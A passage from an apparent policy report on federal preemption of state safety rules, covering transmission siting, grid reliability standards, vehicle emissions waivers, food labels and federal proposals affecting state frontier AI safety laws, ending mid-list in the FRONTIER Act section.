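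The grid later outgrew this arrangement. *Transmission* (Kelinsky 2023) gives the standard example of a line that must cross State B to carry power from State A to State C. The landowners in State B get the towers, but its customers may get little or no electricity from the line. A state commission normally asks whether its own residents need a line, so State B can refuse one that would benefit the region as a whole. The Congressional Research Service's *Electricity Transmission Permitting Reform* reports that critics object to one state blocking a project its neighbors support, while defenders reply that states should be free to protect their own citizens. Both sides describe the process accurately but disagree about whose interests should count.

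### The steps in section 216

Congress gave FERC less power over transmission lines than over gas pipelines. Under the 2005 version of section 216, a developer could get a federal permit only after four things had happened.

1. The Department of Energy studied congestion on the grid, in consultation with the affected states. Congestion occurs when lines are too full to carry the cheapest available power to the people who want it.
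2. The department designated a national interest electric transmission corridor, an area where congestion was harming consumers. Designation was optional.
3. A state failed to approve a line in the corridor in one of the ways the statute listed. For example, the state might have no authority to consider benefits to other states, or it might have "withheld approval" for more than a year.
4. FERC found that the line would serve the public interest, significantly reduce congestion and benefit consumers, among other things.

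A FERC permit let its holder take private land by eminent domain but not state-owned land, which a gas pipeline company can condemn. Three or more neighboring states could also keep FERC out in most cases by forming a siting compact.

Developers also had reason to hesitate before asking FERC to overrule a state. Most transmission builders are utilities, and the state commission that refuses a line usually also sets the utility's retail rates, so going to FERC could hurt the utility even if it worked. Southern California Edison came closest to trying. After Arizona rejected its proposed line to California in 2007, the company began FERC's preliminary process in 2008 but gave up in 2009 without applying for a permit.

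### Two defeats in court

Under FERC's 2006 rules, a state had "withheld approval" if it either rejected an application or failed to decide on it. Environmental groups and state regulators challenged that reading in *Piedmont Environmental Council v. FERC* (2009), with support from fourteen states. The Fourth Circuit held 2–1 that the phrase "does not include" the denial of an application.

The majority read the clause in light of the other triggers on the list, which covered special circumstances, such as a state that lacked authority or attached conditions that would ruin the project. According to Troutman Energy Report's *Court Overturns FERC on Backstop Siting Authority* (2009), the judges reasoned that Congress was unlikely to have put a power to overrule every refusal in the middle of that list. Judge Traxler dissented, reading the clause to cover any application that had gone more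 than a year without state approval.

The majority's reading is defensible, since "withheld for more than 1 year" describes a continuing delay better than a decision made on a particular day. But oddly, it meant that a state could lose control of a line by taking more than a year to decide or by approving it on impossible terms, but not by promptly rejecting it. A commission that wanted to keep a line out could therefore do so by denying the application within a year. Utilities asked the Supreme Court to take the case, but FERC opposed the request in its *Brief for the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission in Opposition*, and the Court declined in January 2010.

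In the second defeat, *California Wilderness Coalition v. Department of Energy* (2011), the Ninth Circuit threw out both corridors the department had designated in 2007, along with the congestion study behind them. The corridors, one in the Mid-Atlantic and one in the Southwest, together covered more than 100 million acres in ten states. The statute required the department to consult the affected states during the study, but the department had only invited them to comment like everyone else and had not shared the modeling data they needed to check its work. The court also found that the department should have considered the corridors' environmental effects.

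Unlike *Piedmont*, this ruling left the department's power intact. The department could have consulted the states, redone the study and designated the corridors again. Over the next decade it published more congestion studies but designated no corridors, so FERC could not use its permitting power anywhere, even when a state failed to act on an application.

Section 216 may still have had some influence before the courts weakened it. In 2008, Pennsylvania, West Virginia and Virginia approved the Trans-Allegheny Interstate Line, which ran through the Mid-Atlantic corridor, and the possibility of a federal permit may have encouraged them. But grid planners had warned of overloads in the region, so the states had reason to approve the line regardless of federal pressure. One approved line is not enough to show whether Section 216 made a difference.

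### Grain Belt Express

Grain Belt Express is a proposed transmission line of about 800 miles from western Kansas across Missouri and Illinois to the Indiana border. It was originally meant to carry power from wind farms. Clean Line Energy Partners began developing it around 2010 and later sold it to a larger company, Invenergy. The line needed approval from each state, and the table lists the main decisions in the three states with most of the route.

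| Year | Decision |
|---|---|
| 2013 | Kansas approves the route |
| 2015 | Missouri refuses; Illinois approves |
| 2017 | Missouri refuses a second application |
| 2018 | An Illinois appeals court overturns that state's approval; the Missouri Supreme Court overturns the second refusal |
| 2019 | Missouri approves |
| 2023 | Illinois approves a new application; Missouri approves a larger project |
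| 2024 | An Illinois appeals court overturns the new approval |

The reasons varied. In 2015 Missouri's commission concluded that the burden on landowners outweighed the benefit to the state, which would receive only about an eighth of the power. In 2017 most of the commissioners favored the line but believed a recent state court ruling required every county on the route to consent first. In Illinois, the first court decision depended on whether a company that did not yet own utility property in the state could count as a public utility. In the second, the court found that Invenergy had not shown it could finance the project. Invenergy appealed to the state's supreme court.

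FERC could not have helped with any of this, because its siting power applied only inside a federal corridor and none existed. Even inside one, after *Piedmont*, a refusal like Missouri's in 2015 would not have triggered that power. Section 216 did cover developers who could not apply to a state because they served no customers there, a problem close to Clean Line's in Illinois, but again only in a corridor. By mid-2025, about fifteen years after Clean Line started, the line was still not carrying power.

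Between Missouri's first refusal and its approval, a group of the state's municipal utilities agreed to buy some of the line's capacity at a low price. Invenergy later raised Missouri's share to half of a larger project. A state veto can therefore force a developer to offer more to the people along the route. Ostrow's point about the subsidy in federal siting applies here, because a federal permit in 2015 would have spared Clean Line that negotiation. Whether the better deal justified a four-year delay depends partly on how much the delay cost customers farther east.

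State siting doesn't always go this way. North Dakota's commission approved the state's part of the North Plains Connector in early December 2026, as Thompson (2026) reports in *PSC approves North Plains Connector project*. The line would link three grids and already had support from utilities and the Department of Energy, according to Canary Media's *This novel power line could link 3 grids across 3 time zones*.

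### Repairing the law and canceling the corridors

Congress revised section 216 in the 2021 infrastructure law to "amend and clarify" FERC's power, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federalism and the Electricity Markets* (2025). The law explicitly lets FERC act when a state denies a project, which reverses *Piedmont*. The Department of Energy may now designate areas where it expects congestion, as well as those that already have it. But a developer must show that it has made good-faith efforts to deal with landowners before it can use eminent domain.

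FERC put these changes into effect in May 2024 with Order 1977. The order sets out a code of conduct that developers can follow to show good faith, and it requires them to send landowners a statement of their rights. FERC had also proposed letting developers start its preliminary process while a state was still considering an application, which would have saved up to a year, but FERC dropped the idea after states objected.

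The Department of Energy proposed ten corridors that same month. One largely followed Grain Belt's route and met strong opposition from farmers. In December 2024 the department dropped that corridor and six others. It kept three, around Lake Erie, in the Southwest and on tribal lands in the northern Plains. On August 12, 2026, Energy Secretary Chris Wright canceled those three as well. In *Energy Secretary Announces Cancellation of Three Proposed National Interest Electric Transmission Corridors* (2026), the department said the designation process had failed to improve reliability or lower costs and had caused "confusion and concern" in some communities. The first complaint is hard to assess, because the department never finished designating a corridor under the amended law. The department also tied the corridors to the previous administration's climate policy.

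The 2021 amendment fixed the flaw the Fourth Circuit had found, but FERC never got to use it. Congress had left the first step to a cabinet department's discretion, so one administration could abandon another's work without going to court or changing the statute.

Congress tried again within months with the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act, a permitting package from December 2026. The law extends FERC's backstop siting beyond national corridors (Orrick, *The President Signs Law to Speed Transmission Development, Shift Data Center Costs*, 2026). As introduced, the bill abolished the corridors and let FERC permit lines in the public interest (DiGangi, *Senate permitting bill would expand federal role in transmission siting*, 2026). The law removes the corridor-designation step that had stalled section 216 since 2011, though FERC has not yet had time to permit anything under it.

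### How section 215 made reliability rules binding

On August 14, 2003, several high-voltage lines in northern Ohio shut off after sagging into trees that the utility FirstEnergy had not trimmed. An alarm system had failed, so FirstEnergy's operators did not realize how serious the problem was. Other lines overloaded carrying the extra power, and within a few hours about 50 million people in eight states and Ontario had lost electricity.

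The North American Electric Reliability Council (NERC), which utilities had set up after an earlier blackout, already had standards for running the grid that prohibited much of this, but it could not fine anyone for ignoring them. A joint US-Canadian investigation found that FirstEnergy had broken several of the standards. Its first recommendation was to make them mandatory, which NERC had wanted for years. Congress did so in section 215.

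The law divides the work between industry and government. NERC, now a FERC-certified corporation, drafts standards through committees of technical experts, and representatives of utilities, large customers and other groups vote on them. FERC can approve a standard, send it back, or order NERC to address a particular problem, but it cannot write the standard itself. NERC and six regional bodies audit companies and impose penalties, subject to FERC review, that can exceed $1 million a day for each violation. The standards bind every owner, operator and user of the high-voltage grid, including city-owned utilities and most of Texas, which FERC otherwise hardly regulates.

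The savings clause lets states act to protect the safety, adequacy and reliability of electric service within their borders, as long as they do nothing "inconsistent with any reliability standard". If someone alleges a conflict, FERC has 90 days to decide whether there is one. Neither FERC nor NERC may use section 215 to order a company to build a power plant or a line. The federal standards do not cover local distribution lines.

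Section 215 is therefore mostly floor preemption, but it is not entirely clear whether states can set stricter rules. The savings clause ends with an exception that lets New York require greater reliability, if this does not reduce reliability elsewhere. That could suggest that a stricter rule in another state is inconsistent with the federal standards. The question has rarely mattered, because states had few grid operating rules for the federal ones to displace.

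### Whether the grid became more reliable

NERC's first 83 mandatory standards took effect in June 2007, less than two years after Congress acted. Regulators enforced them. Florida Power & Light, for example, agreed to a $25 million penalty in 2009 over a blackout the year before. Outages caused by trees growing into major lines, which started the 2003 blackout, have become rare, and North America has not had another blackout on that scale.

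The last fact is weaker evidence than it sounds. Failures that large happened only a few times in the four decades before 2003, so a couple of decades without one could be partly luck. Software and sensors also improved over the same period. In September 2011 a smaller cascade cut off power to about 2.7 million customers in Arizona, Southern California and Mexico. Investigators again found that operators could not see enough of what was happening on neighboring systems, even though binding standards had been in force for four years.

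The system responded more slowly to the risk of cold weather. After a freeze in February 2011 knocked out power plants in Texas, federal and NERC staff recommended that plants prepare better for winter, and NERC issued voluntary guidance. In February 2021 a worse freeze cut power to more than 4.5 million Texas homes and businesses, and the state attributed 246 deaths to the storm. In August 2021, ten years after the staff recommendation, FERC approved the first mandatory standards for cold-weather preparation. The delay resembles PHMSA's delays on pipelines, but it had an additional cause, because the companies that would have to pay to meet a standard help write it. But Texas kept its own authority to require winter preparation throughout that decade and did not use it effectively either.

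Section 215 probably improved safety. It made voluntary rules mandatory, took little power away from the states, and dealt with at least one known cause of large blackouts. Nobody can measure the size of the improvement, because there is no comparable grid without the standards.

### Siting, money and landowners

Section 215, on reliability, was easier to carry out than section 216, on siting. The reliability standards already existed, an organization was ready to run them, and the industry wanted them. No state had to give up a decision it was used to making, and the cost of trimming trees and training operators was spread over millions of bills. Section 216 let the federal government take a power that states valued and use it on behalf of outsiders, against landowners who knew exactly what they would lose. It also worked only if every step succeeded, whereas section 215 required FERC to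 certify an organization and made compliance mandatory.

ACEG (2025), a coalition that campaigns for more transmission, blames mostly siting. It compares power lines with interstate gas pipelines, which also cross several states, need land and face environmental review, and it attributes the larger gas network to the easier federal process. The comparison suggests that landowner opposition alone doesn't explain the difference, because pipelines face plenty of it too. A power line's opponents, unlike a pipeline's, can win before a state commission. But pipeline developers also usually have customers under contract before they apply, while many proposed power lines have none.

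Cost allocation, the rules for deciding who pays for a line, is the most serious rival explanation. Clean Line's other large project, the Plains & Eastern line from Oklahoma to Tennessee, helps to test it. That project also ran into a state that would not approve it, Arkansas, but in 2016 the Department of Energy agreed to take part under a separate provision of the 2005 Act, which allowed the line to go ahead there without the state's approval. Even with federal siting power, the project collapsed in 2018, mainly because the Tennessee Valley Authority, the large federal utility at the other end, would not commit to buying the power.

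Transmission lines fared better in the Midwest, where the states kept full siting authority. In 2011 the region's grid operator, MISO, approved 17 projects and spread the cost across customers throughout its territory. Developers finished nearly all of them within about twelve years. The last one, between Iowa and Wisconsin, was late largely because of lawsuits over its crossing of a federal wildlife refuge. The projects show that state siting can work when the states on the route share in the benefits and it is already settled who will pay. They do not prove that cost sharing would get every long line built, because these lines were shorter than Grain Belt and most served the states they crossed.

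Neither explanation fully accounts for Grain Belt. Its developers planned to charge the buyers of its capacity, so Missouri was not refusing to pay for it. The state objected that its landowners would be burdened for other people's benefit, and a federal permit could have overridden that objection. In Illinois, however, the second court loss was about financing, which a siting permit would not have supplied. A working section 216 would probably have saved Grain Belt several years but would not have guaranteed its construction.

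Congress seems to have accepted that siting is only part of the problem. The Congressional Research Service (2026) says that much of the interest in transmission permitting concerns issues other than permits. The transmission title in the September text of the new law, the U.S. Senate's *Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act of 2026* (2026), has fifteen sections. Only the first is about permitting new lines, and most of the others deal with planning, competition, costs and grid connections. In *The bipartisan permitting bill gets transmission right*, Lala (2026) highlights the act's federal framework for cost allocation and its requirement that planners look beyond their own regions. Representative Josh Harder, a California Democrat, called cost sharing "by far probably the most important part of this bill" in an interview for DiGangi's *BAAJA gives federal regulators 'bigger hammer'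 to break transmission blocks* (2026).

Congress changed the rules on siting and on payment in the same law, so if developers now build more interstate lines, it will be hard to tell how much the stronger siting power contributed. The best evidence would be lines that already had customers and financing when a state refused them, and that FERC then approved.

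## When does preemption weaken safety rules, and when does it standardize them?

Federal pipeline law raised protection in states that had no safety rules, but it also stopped Seattle from ordering a pressure test. Those who say preemption weakens safety rules and those who say it only standardizes them can both cite that law, because "weaken" has several meanings. This section uses five measures to separate those meanings.

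- **Strictness on the first day:** how demanding the federal rule is when it takes effect, compared with the rules it displaces.
- **Coverage:** how many companies, places and hazards a binding rule reaches.
- **Speed of updating:** how long it takes for new evidence of danger to change the rule.
- **Enforcement:** who may inspect companies and penalize them, and whether they have the staff to do it.
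- **Remedies for victims:** what an injured person can still win in court.

Preemption can change the last two without changing any safety rule. Before the 2008 financial crisis, some states tried to police abusive mortgage lending. The Regulatory Review's *In Defense of Regulatory Federalism* describes how the federal agency that supervises national banks then barred states from enforcing their consumer protection rules against those banks, which were major funders of subprime lenders. In 2009 the Supreme Court restored part of the states' enforcement power by letting them sue to enforce laws that federal law had not displaced.

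Remedies also affect how much regulators learn. Buzbee points out that injury lawsuits involve different people from a rulemaking, with different incentives and ways of getting evidence. A plaintiff's lawyer can force a company to hand over documents that no regulator has asked for. A law that ends such suits may therefore slow updates to the rules.

### Scoring three federal safety regimes

The table applies the measures to three of the infrastructure regimes and compares each regime with the state or voluntary rules that came before it. The row on updating makes no comparison and describes only how quickly the federal bodies acted.

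| Measure | Radio emissions | Interstate pipeline safety | Grid reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strictness on the first day | Unclear; federal limits are close to international ones | Higher where states had weak rules or none, lower in a few places | Higher; voluntary standards became binding |
| Coverage | Wider; one set of limits nationwide | Wider, but older lines escape some new standards | Wider; nearly the whole high-voltage grid |
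| Speed of updating | Very slow; same limits since 1996 | Slow; up to 12 years after San Bruno | Mixed; first standards within 2 years, winter standards after 10 |
| Enforcement | Narrower; towns cannot apply limits of their own | Mixed; federal inspectors, with help from some states | Stronger; large fines |
| Remedies for victims | Weaker; a court barred a suit over phone radiation | Preserved | Probably little changed |

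All three regimes did well on coverage, and their worst results are mostly on updating. A federal rule covers states that never wrote their own, but everyone then depends on a single body to revise it. The table can't show whether states would have revised their rules faster, and Texas's record on winter preparation is a reason to doubt that they would have.

The difference in remedies comes largely from the statutes' wording. The Pipeline Safety Act states that it does not affect anyone's tort liability, so people hurt in an explosion can still sue under state law. The 1996 telecommunications law has no equally clear sentence about phone radiation, which made the ruling in *Farina* possible.

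### Three states and a federal rule of five

The effect of a federal rule depends heavily on the type of preemption. Suppose three states with equal populations face the same hazard, and a single number measures how strict each state's rule is. State A has no rule and scores 0, State B scores 4, and State C scores 8. Congress is considering a federal rule that would score 5.

| Regime | State A | State B | State C | Every state, if all firms follow the strictest rule |
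|---|---|---|---|---|
| State rules only | 0 | 4 | 8 | 8 |
| Federal floor of 5 | 5 | 5 | 8 | 8 |
| Uniform standard of 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Moratorium | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the first three columns of numbers, firms do only what each state requires. The floor raises the average from 4 to 6 and leaves nobody with less protection. The uniform standard raises the average to 5, but State C drops from 8 to 5. Whether that counts as weakening depends partly on where people live. If State C had more than half the population, and A and B split the rest equally, the uniform standard would lower average protection per person.

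Now suppose firms sell one product everywhere and build it to State C's rule. People in all three states already have protection of 8. The uniform standard lets firms cut it to 5 in every state, including State A, which appears to gain because it had no rule. Some firms might stay at 8 by choice, but no state could make them. Predicting the effect of a federal rule therefore requires knowing what companies do in states with weak rules, as well as comparing the federal rule with state statutes.

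The result changes again over time. If adequate safety requires a 5 today and one point more each year, but the federal rule stays the same, the uniform standard is exactly right today, 3 points short after three years and 10 points short after ten. Under a federal floor, State C's rule is adequate for the first three years, and the state may then raise it. States A and B fall behind as fast as they would under the uniform standard, unless they also raise their rules or firms follow State C's.

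Regular review would recover much of the loss. Measured at the start of each year for ten years, the uniform standard's shortfalls add up to 45 points in each state. If the regulator raised the rule to the required level after five years, the total would be 20. A uniform standard that the regulator actually reviews could therefore protect people in State A better than a floor that nobody raises.

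The example favors strict rules in one respect. State C's 8 is 3 points higher than necessary on the first day, and the excess costs money without making people safer. If firms follow State C's rule everywhere, customers in the other two states also pay for the excess. If a hazard turns out to be smaller than people feared, a ceiling of 5 would look better than a floor.

### Where the numbers come from

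The example takes the states' choices as given. Four theories try to explain how states, companies and Congress arrive at them.

A common argument for federal floors is that states would otherwise weaken their rules to attract employers, in a race to the bottom. The law professor Richard Revesz attacked this argument in 1992. In *The Race to the Bottom and Federal Environmental Regulation*, a reply to his critics, Revesz (1997) argues that a state competing for industry is selling firms the right to locate there, and that people usually think competition between sellers is good. He relies on a model by the economists Wallace Oates and Robert Schwab. As Revesz (1997) explains in *Federalism and Environmental Regulation*, the model assumes that capital moves freely between states, workers stay put, residents have identical tastes and no pollution crosses a border. New investment raises wages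 but also pollution, so a state relaxes its standard only until the extra wages stop making up for the extra pollution. In the model, this is also the best result for the country.

If the model is right, State A's 0 may be what its residents want, and a federal floor of 5 could leave them worse off. Revesz adds that even if states were in a race to the bottom, a federal floor would not end it, because states that could no longer compete on pollution rules would compete on something else, such as worker safety.

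Critics including Daniel Esty and Kirsten Engel object that states act strategically, unlike small sellers in a perfect market. Revesz agrees but answers that strategic behavior can make rules too strict as easily as too lax. His reply is fair in theory but leaves open which error is more common. A bigger limitation is the premise that harm stays inside the state, and Revesz himself says that harm crossing state lines is a compelling reason for federal rules. Even then, the federal rule has to target the harm that crosses state lines. The Clean Air Act of 1970 set standards for local air quality, which gave states a reason to favor tall smokestacks that sent the pollution elsewhere. The number of stacks over 500 feet in the country rose from two in 1970 to more than 180 by 1985.

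Revesz also separates rules about products from rules about processes. He thinks a uniform standard can make sense for a car, because different state design requirements would break up the national market and raise costs. Rules about how a factory operates can vary between states while its goods still sell everywhere. By that reasoning, the case for uniformity is stronger for phone designs than for pipeline inspections.

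In *Trading Up* (1995), the political scientist David Vogel described a race in the other direction, the "California effect," in which a large, strict market raises standards elsewhere, as in the last column of the example. It requires a market too valuable to abandon and a product that is cheaper to make in one version than in two. Firms that already meet the strict rule may then support extending it, since their rivals would have to meet it too. The main objection is that firms can often make a different version for each market. For years, carmakers built one version of some models for California and another for the rest of the country. Work at a fixed site, such as pipeline testing, is even easier to vary by location.

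Hills (2007) argues in *Against Preemption* that Congress prefers to avoid divisive issues and leave them to agencies. State laws that burden business disrupt this habit, because the affected companies ask Congress for preemption. Businesses have a more consistent interest in seeking preemption than anyone has in opposing it, so Hills wants courts to read unclear federal statutes as leaving state law in place. Businesses would then have to get a bill passed to preempt it. The resulting debate would also be more visible, because opponents of preemption tend to rely on publicity.

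However, putting an issue before Congress does not determine what Congress will do. Companies with enough influence to get a bill may get one that sets a weak federal rule or no rule at all. Hills also sets aside whether the state laws are any good, and a bad one can impose costs for years before Congress acts. His theory also implies that once Congress forbids states to legislate, they lose their best means of making industry ask for an updated federal law. The FCC's radio limits fit that account, since no company had to worry about a state adopting a different limit.

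Buzbee's preference for floors assumes that a single regulator may err or fall behind, and that another institution will at least sometimes do better. San Bruno, where the state was in charge, counts against the second assumption. A floor also prevents states from relaxing a federal minimum that is needlessly strict. Buzbee's argument is therefore strongest for hazards that are growing or poorly understood, where a rule that is too lax would do more damage than one that is too strict.

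### Vehicle emissions and California's waiver

Fu and Phillips-Robins describe three cases that provide some test of these theories, but they chose the cases to illustrate lessons, not to form a representative sample.

California issued the country's first limits on car emissions in the early 1960s, in response to smog over Los Angeles. The car industry opposed them, then argued that California was a special case that other states didn't need to copy. It called for national standards only when states including New York and Pennsylvania began considering their own. Congress authorized federal standards in 1965 and overrode state ones in 1967, but allowed California to seek waivers. Hills's theory explains this sequence well, because the industry wanted a federal law only after several states threatened to pass their own.

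The arrangement was a uniform federal standard with an exception for California. Since 1977, other states have been able to adopt California's standards in place of the federal ones, and more than a dozen have. Carmakers faced at most two sets of rules, while California could keep tightening its own as evidence and technology changed. This gave the country much of what Buzbee wants from a floor, with a fairly small loss of uniformity.

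But the exception depends on federal permission. In 2025 Congress rescinded the waiver behind California's plan to end sales of new gas-powered cars by 2035, after Toyota, General Motors and other companies lobbied for relief. In June 2026 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) sent Congress four more waivers, covering cars, trucks and lawn equipment, one of them from 2009. The agency used the Congressional Review Act, which lets the Senate repeal a regulation by simple majority. California sued, arguing that a waiver is not a regulation. On September 2 Judge Beryl Howell blocked the move with a preliminary injunction (Shepardson, 2026, *US judge bars EPA effort to send California vehicle emissions rules*). The four waivers remained in place for the time being, and California's challenge to the 2025 repeal was still pending.

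In February, the EPA's *Rescission of the Greenhouse Gas Endangerment Finding* (2026) repealed all federal greenhouse gas standards for vehicles. The agency says in its summary of the *Final Rule* (2026) that it has no authority to set such standards without the finding it withdrew. Yet it maintains that federal law still preempts state rules and lawsuits on vehicle greenhouse gases, according to Beveridge & Diamond's *EPA Strikes at the Roots of Federal GHG Regulations*. The National Law Review notes that states would still need an EPA waiver to regulate these emissions.

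If the EPA is right, the uniform standard for greenhouse gases has become a moratorium without Congress amending the preemption clause. In the example, three 5s would become three 0s. The EPA has a textual argument, because the clause bars state standards on emissions from new vehicles and does not expressly require a matching federal standard. Opponents can answer that Congress did not mean to leave a pollutant unregulated. Groups announced challenges to the repeal immediately, so courts will probably decide.

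### Two kinds of food label

In the late 1980s, many states were considering laws on nutrition labels, and food manufacturers lobbied Congress to preempt them. The first Bush administration doubted that preemption was needed, and state leaders feared weak federal rules and distant enforcement. Congress addressed those fears by writing tough rules that states could enforce but not change. The administration then supported the bill, which became law in 1990.

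Federal nutrition labeling is probably the best example of preemption that standardized rules without weakening them. Shoppers in every state got the same detailed label, and state officials could act against violators without waiting for the federal government. But updates were slow. A consumer group petitioned the Food and Drug Administration in 1994 to put trans fat on the label, and the agency didn't issue the rule until 2003.

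In 2016, by contrast, a weaker federal standard replaced Vermont's labeling law for genetically modified food. It gave companies options such as a code that shoppers had to scan with a phone. The ban on state labeling rules took effect at once, but companies did not have to comply with the federal rule until January 2022, so for about five and a half years the federal law worked as a moratorium on mandatory labeling.

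Vermont is small, but its law had some of the effect Vogel described. Before the law began to apply, General Mills announced that it would label its products nationwide because separate packages for one state would cost too much. The industry also had reason to fear more such laws, since Connecticut and Maine had passed requirements that would begin once enough other states joined them, and about half the states had bills or ballot measures pending.

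Both federal label laws followed the threat of many state laws, so that threat can't explain why one was strong and the other weak. A more likely explanation is how much support the state rules had. The nutrition bill had to satisfy skeptics in the administration and the states, while Vermont's law had little expert backing. Fu and Phillips-Robins report a broad consensus that genetically modified foods posed no additional risk, and many people thought that prominent labels would confuse shoppers. A lower score for strictness means less protection only if the stricter rule was preventing harm, so the federal law weakened a disclosure rule but probably made nobody less safe.

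### The terms that separate the outcomes

Whether preemption weakens safety rules or standardizes them depends most on whether a federal rule is in force for as long as state laws are preempted. Congress can ensure this by keeping state laws in force until the federal rule takes effect and reviving them if an agency repeals it. The food-labeling law did not keep state laws in force in the interim, and the EPA reads the Clean Air Act as not reviving state laws after a repeal.

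The next factor is whether states can keep stricter rules. The simplest way to let them is a federal minimum that any state may exceed, but the California waiver shows that one strict state, which others may copy, can be enough to keep a national standard rising. It also shows the risk of requiring that state to get federal permission. Losing stricter state rules does the most harm when the hazard is changing quickly or when companies have been following the strictest rule nationwide. It does much less harm when the science is settled and the federal rule is already good.

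If a federal statute bars states from setting stricter rules, it needs to name who must update the federal rule and when. A deadline alone may not achieve much, because the Department of Transportation often missed its deadlines on pipelines. Congress could let the preemption lapse if the agency misses its review. Companies that value uniformity would then have a reason to press for the review, which would restore some of the pressure that Hills thinks state laws create.

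Enforcement is the easiest power to share, because a state can enforce a federal rule without changing it. Companies keep a single standard, and the public gets more inspectors and prosecutors. The nutrition law shared enforcement this way, and pipeline law partly does so by letting state agencies inspect interstate lines. Fifty attorneys general may interpret the same rule differently, but federal courts can settle those disputes. If only a federal agency may enforce the rule, a budget cut or a change of leadership there can weaken protection in every state, even if the rule itself doesn't change.

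## What would the federal proposals do to state AI safety laws?

Between May 2025 and November 2026, the federal proposals moved from a ten-year ban on state AI rules, with no federal rules to replace them, to a federal minimum that states could exceed. The most detailed proposal is the FRONTIER Act, a House bill from July 2026. Its duties for AI companies mostly match or exceed those in California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. But its preemption clause depends on the word "new", which the bill does not define, so it is unclear whether the bill would override those three laws.

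### What the three laws require

SB 53 took effect in January 2026 and is the only one of the three in force so far. The RAISE Act, which New York amended in 2026, takes effect on January 1, 2027. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) reports that Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on July 6, 2026. Most of it also takes effect on January 1, 2027, but according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, the framework and audit duties start in January 2028.

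Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the Illinois law as closely tracking the definitions, thresholds and structure of the other two laws. All three use the 10^26 threshold and put the heaviest duties on "large" frontier developers, those with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. They define catastrophic risk as the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in damage. Such an incident could happen if a model helped someone build a biological weapon or if it escaped its developer's control.

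A large developer must publish and follow a frontier AI framework, a document explaining how it tests for and reduces catastrophic risks. Any frontier developer must publish a report when it releases a new model. The laws mostly require companies to disclose and follow their own safety plans, and none sets a level of safety that a model must reach.

The laws differ more on reporting and enforcement. If a developer learns that it has lost control of a model and that someone has been hurt, it has 72 hours to report to New York and Illinois, and 15 days to report to California. Only Illinois requires large developers to have an independent audit of their compliance every year. California's maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, while New York and Illinois can go up to $3 million for later violations. According to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate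 Frontier AI*, only the Illinois attorney general may enforce that state's law.

Lawyers disagree about whether this amounts to the patchwork that supporters of preemption object to. Levi and colleagues say the Illinois law adds to a patchwork, while Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) argues that the three states have created "essentially a national framework". The second description seems more accurate for now, because a developer that reports within 72 hours and pays for an annual audit will meet the strictest version of both duties, and the laws don't require it to build a different model for each state. The patchwork argument would be stronger if a fourth state used different definitions or required something that another state forbade.

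Illinois has used preemption to avoid a patchwork of local rules. SB 315 reserves AI regulation to the state, so Chicago cannot pass its own rules. Pritzker was open to federal rules. Before signing the bill, he said that Congress and the president "ought to be passing similar legislation", Capitol News Illinois reported.

### From the 2025 moratorium to the White House framework

The ten-year moratorium that the House passed in May 2025 would have covered much more than safety laws. According to the law firm Bond, Schoeneck & King, it would also have covered rules against bias and rules promoting accuracy and transparency. Senators tried to save the moratorium by shortening it to five years, but the Senate then voted 99–1 to remove it, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

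None of the three safety laws had been enacted at the time of that vote. The House text barred states from enforcing AI laws but not from passing them, so California could still have enacted SB 53 that September. However, it could not have fined anyone under the law until mid-2035.

Republicans proposed language again that November to preempt the enforcement of state AI laws (Quinlan, 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*). Congress did not pass it either, and in December President Trump issued his executive order.

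In March 2026 the White House published a framework recommending that Congress stop states from regulating AI development but leave them their powers over matters such as child safety, fraud and the zoning of data centers. The White House also advised against creating a new federal AI regulator. The proposal would have been narrower than the 2025 text on most subjects, but its effect on the three safety laws would have been much the same. Those laws regulate developers, and the framework included no binding federal duties on catastrophic risk to replace them, so it is best classed as a moratorium on state AI safety laws with many exceptions for other subjects.

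### The June draft

In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft that paired preemption with federal safety duties. Under section 121 of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), no state could "establish, continue in effect, or enforce" a law specifically regulating the development of an AI model. The words "continue in effect" make clear that the ban would cover laws already in force.

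The federal replacement drew heavily on state laws. Large frontier developers would publish and follow a framework, report incidents within 15 days, and hire a federally licensed auditor, called an independent verification organization, every six months. The U.S. attorney general and state attorneys general could all enforce these duties. The draft would have authorized $100 million a year for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department body that would run the system. The center currently gets $15 million, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions*.

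The draft amounted to ceiling preemption with a uniform standard for frontier developers and a moratorium for others. Trahan's office said it would "federalize" SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315, and would preempt California's AB 2013, which makes developers of any size publish a summary of their training data. The draft would have put no equivalent duty on smaller developers. It would also have preempted part of a California law on watermarking AI-generated images, audio and video, and replaced it with voluntary standards.

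The draft's main provisions, including the preemption, the framework and audit duties, and the center, would have expired three years after enactment. Trahan's office presented the expiration as a way of "forcing Congress to remain engaged". The deadline would also have put pressure on AI companies, since state laws would become enforceable again if Congress did nothing.

But Section 121 had no delayed start, so states would have lost their powers on the first day, a year before federal frameworks and audits were due. California would have had to stop enforcing its framework requirement for three years in exchange for a federal one that applied for two. The food-labeling law of 2016 had the same fault, with a longer gap between the loss of state powers and the start of federal requirements.

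The draft also drew an unclear line between development and deployment. It preserved state laws on what happens "upon or after" a model's release. The Future of Privacy Forum points out that many state laws cover both stages, and that a chatbot rule could be preempted if it required a company to change how it trained the model. The safety laws have the same problem. California could have argued that a report on an incident involving a released model concerns deployment, even though the sponsors plainly meant to take over incident reporting.

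### What the FRONTIER Act would bar

Obernolte and Trahan introduced a rewritten bill, H.R. 9925, on July 23 with two more members from each party. The bill is meant to set uniform national standards and avoid a patchwork of state rules, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*.

Section 9 of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) is narrower than the June clause. It covers three subjects:

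- what a developer must disclose about catastrophic risks, including its safety policies and test results
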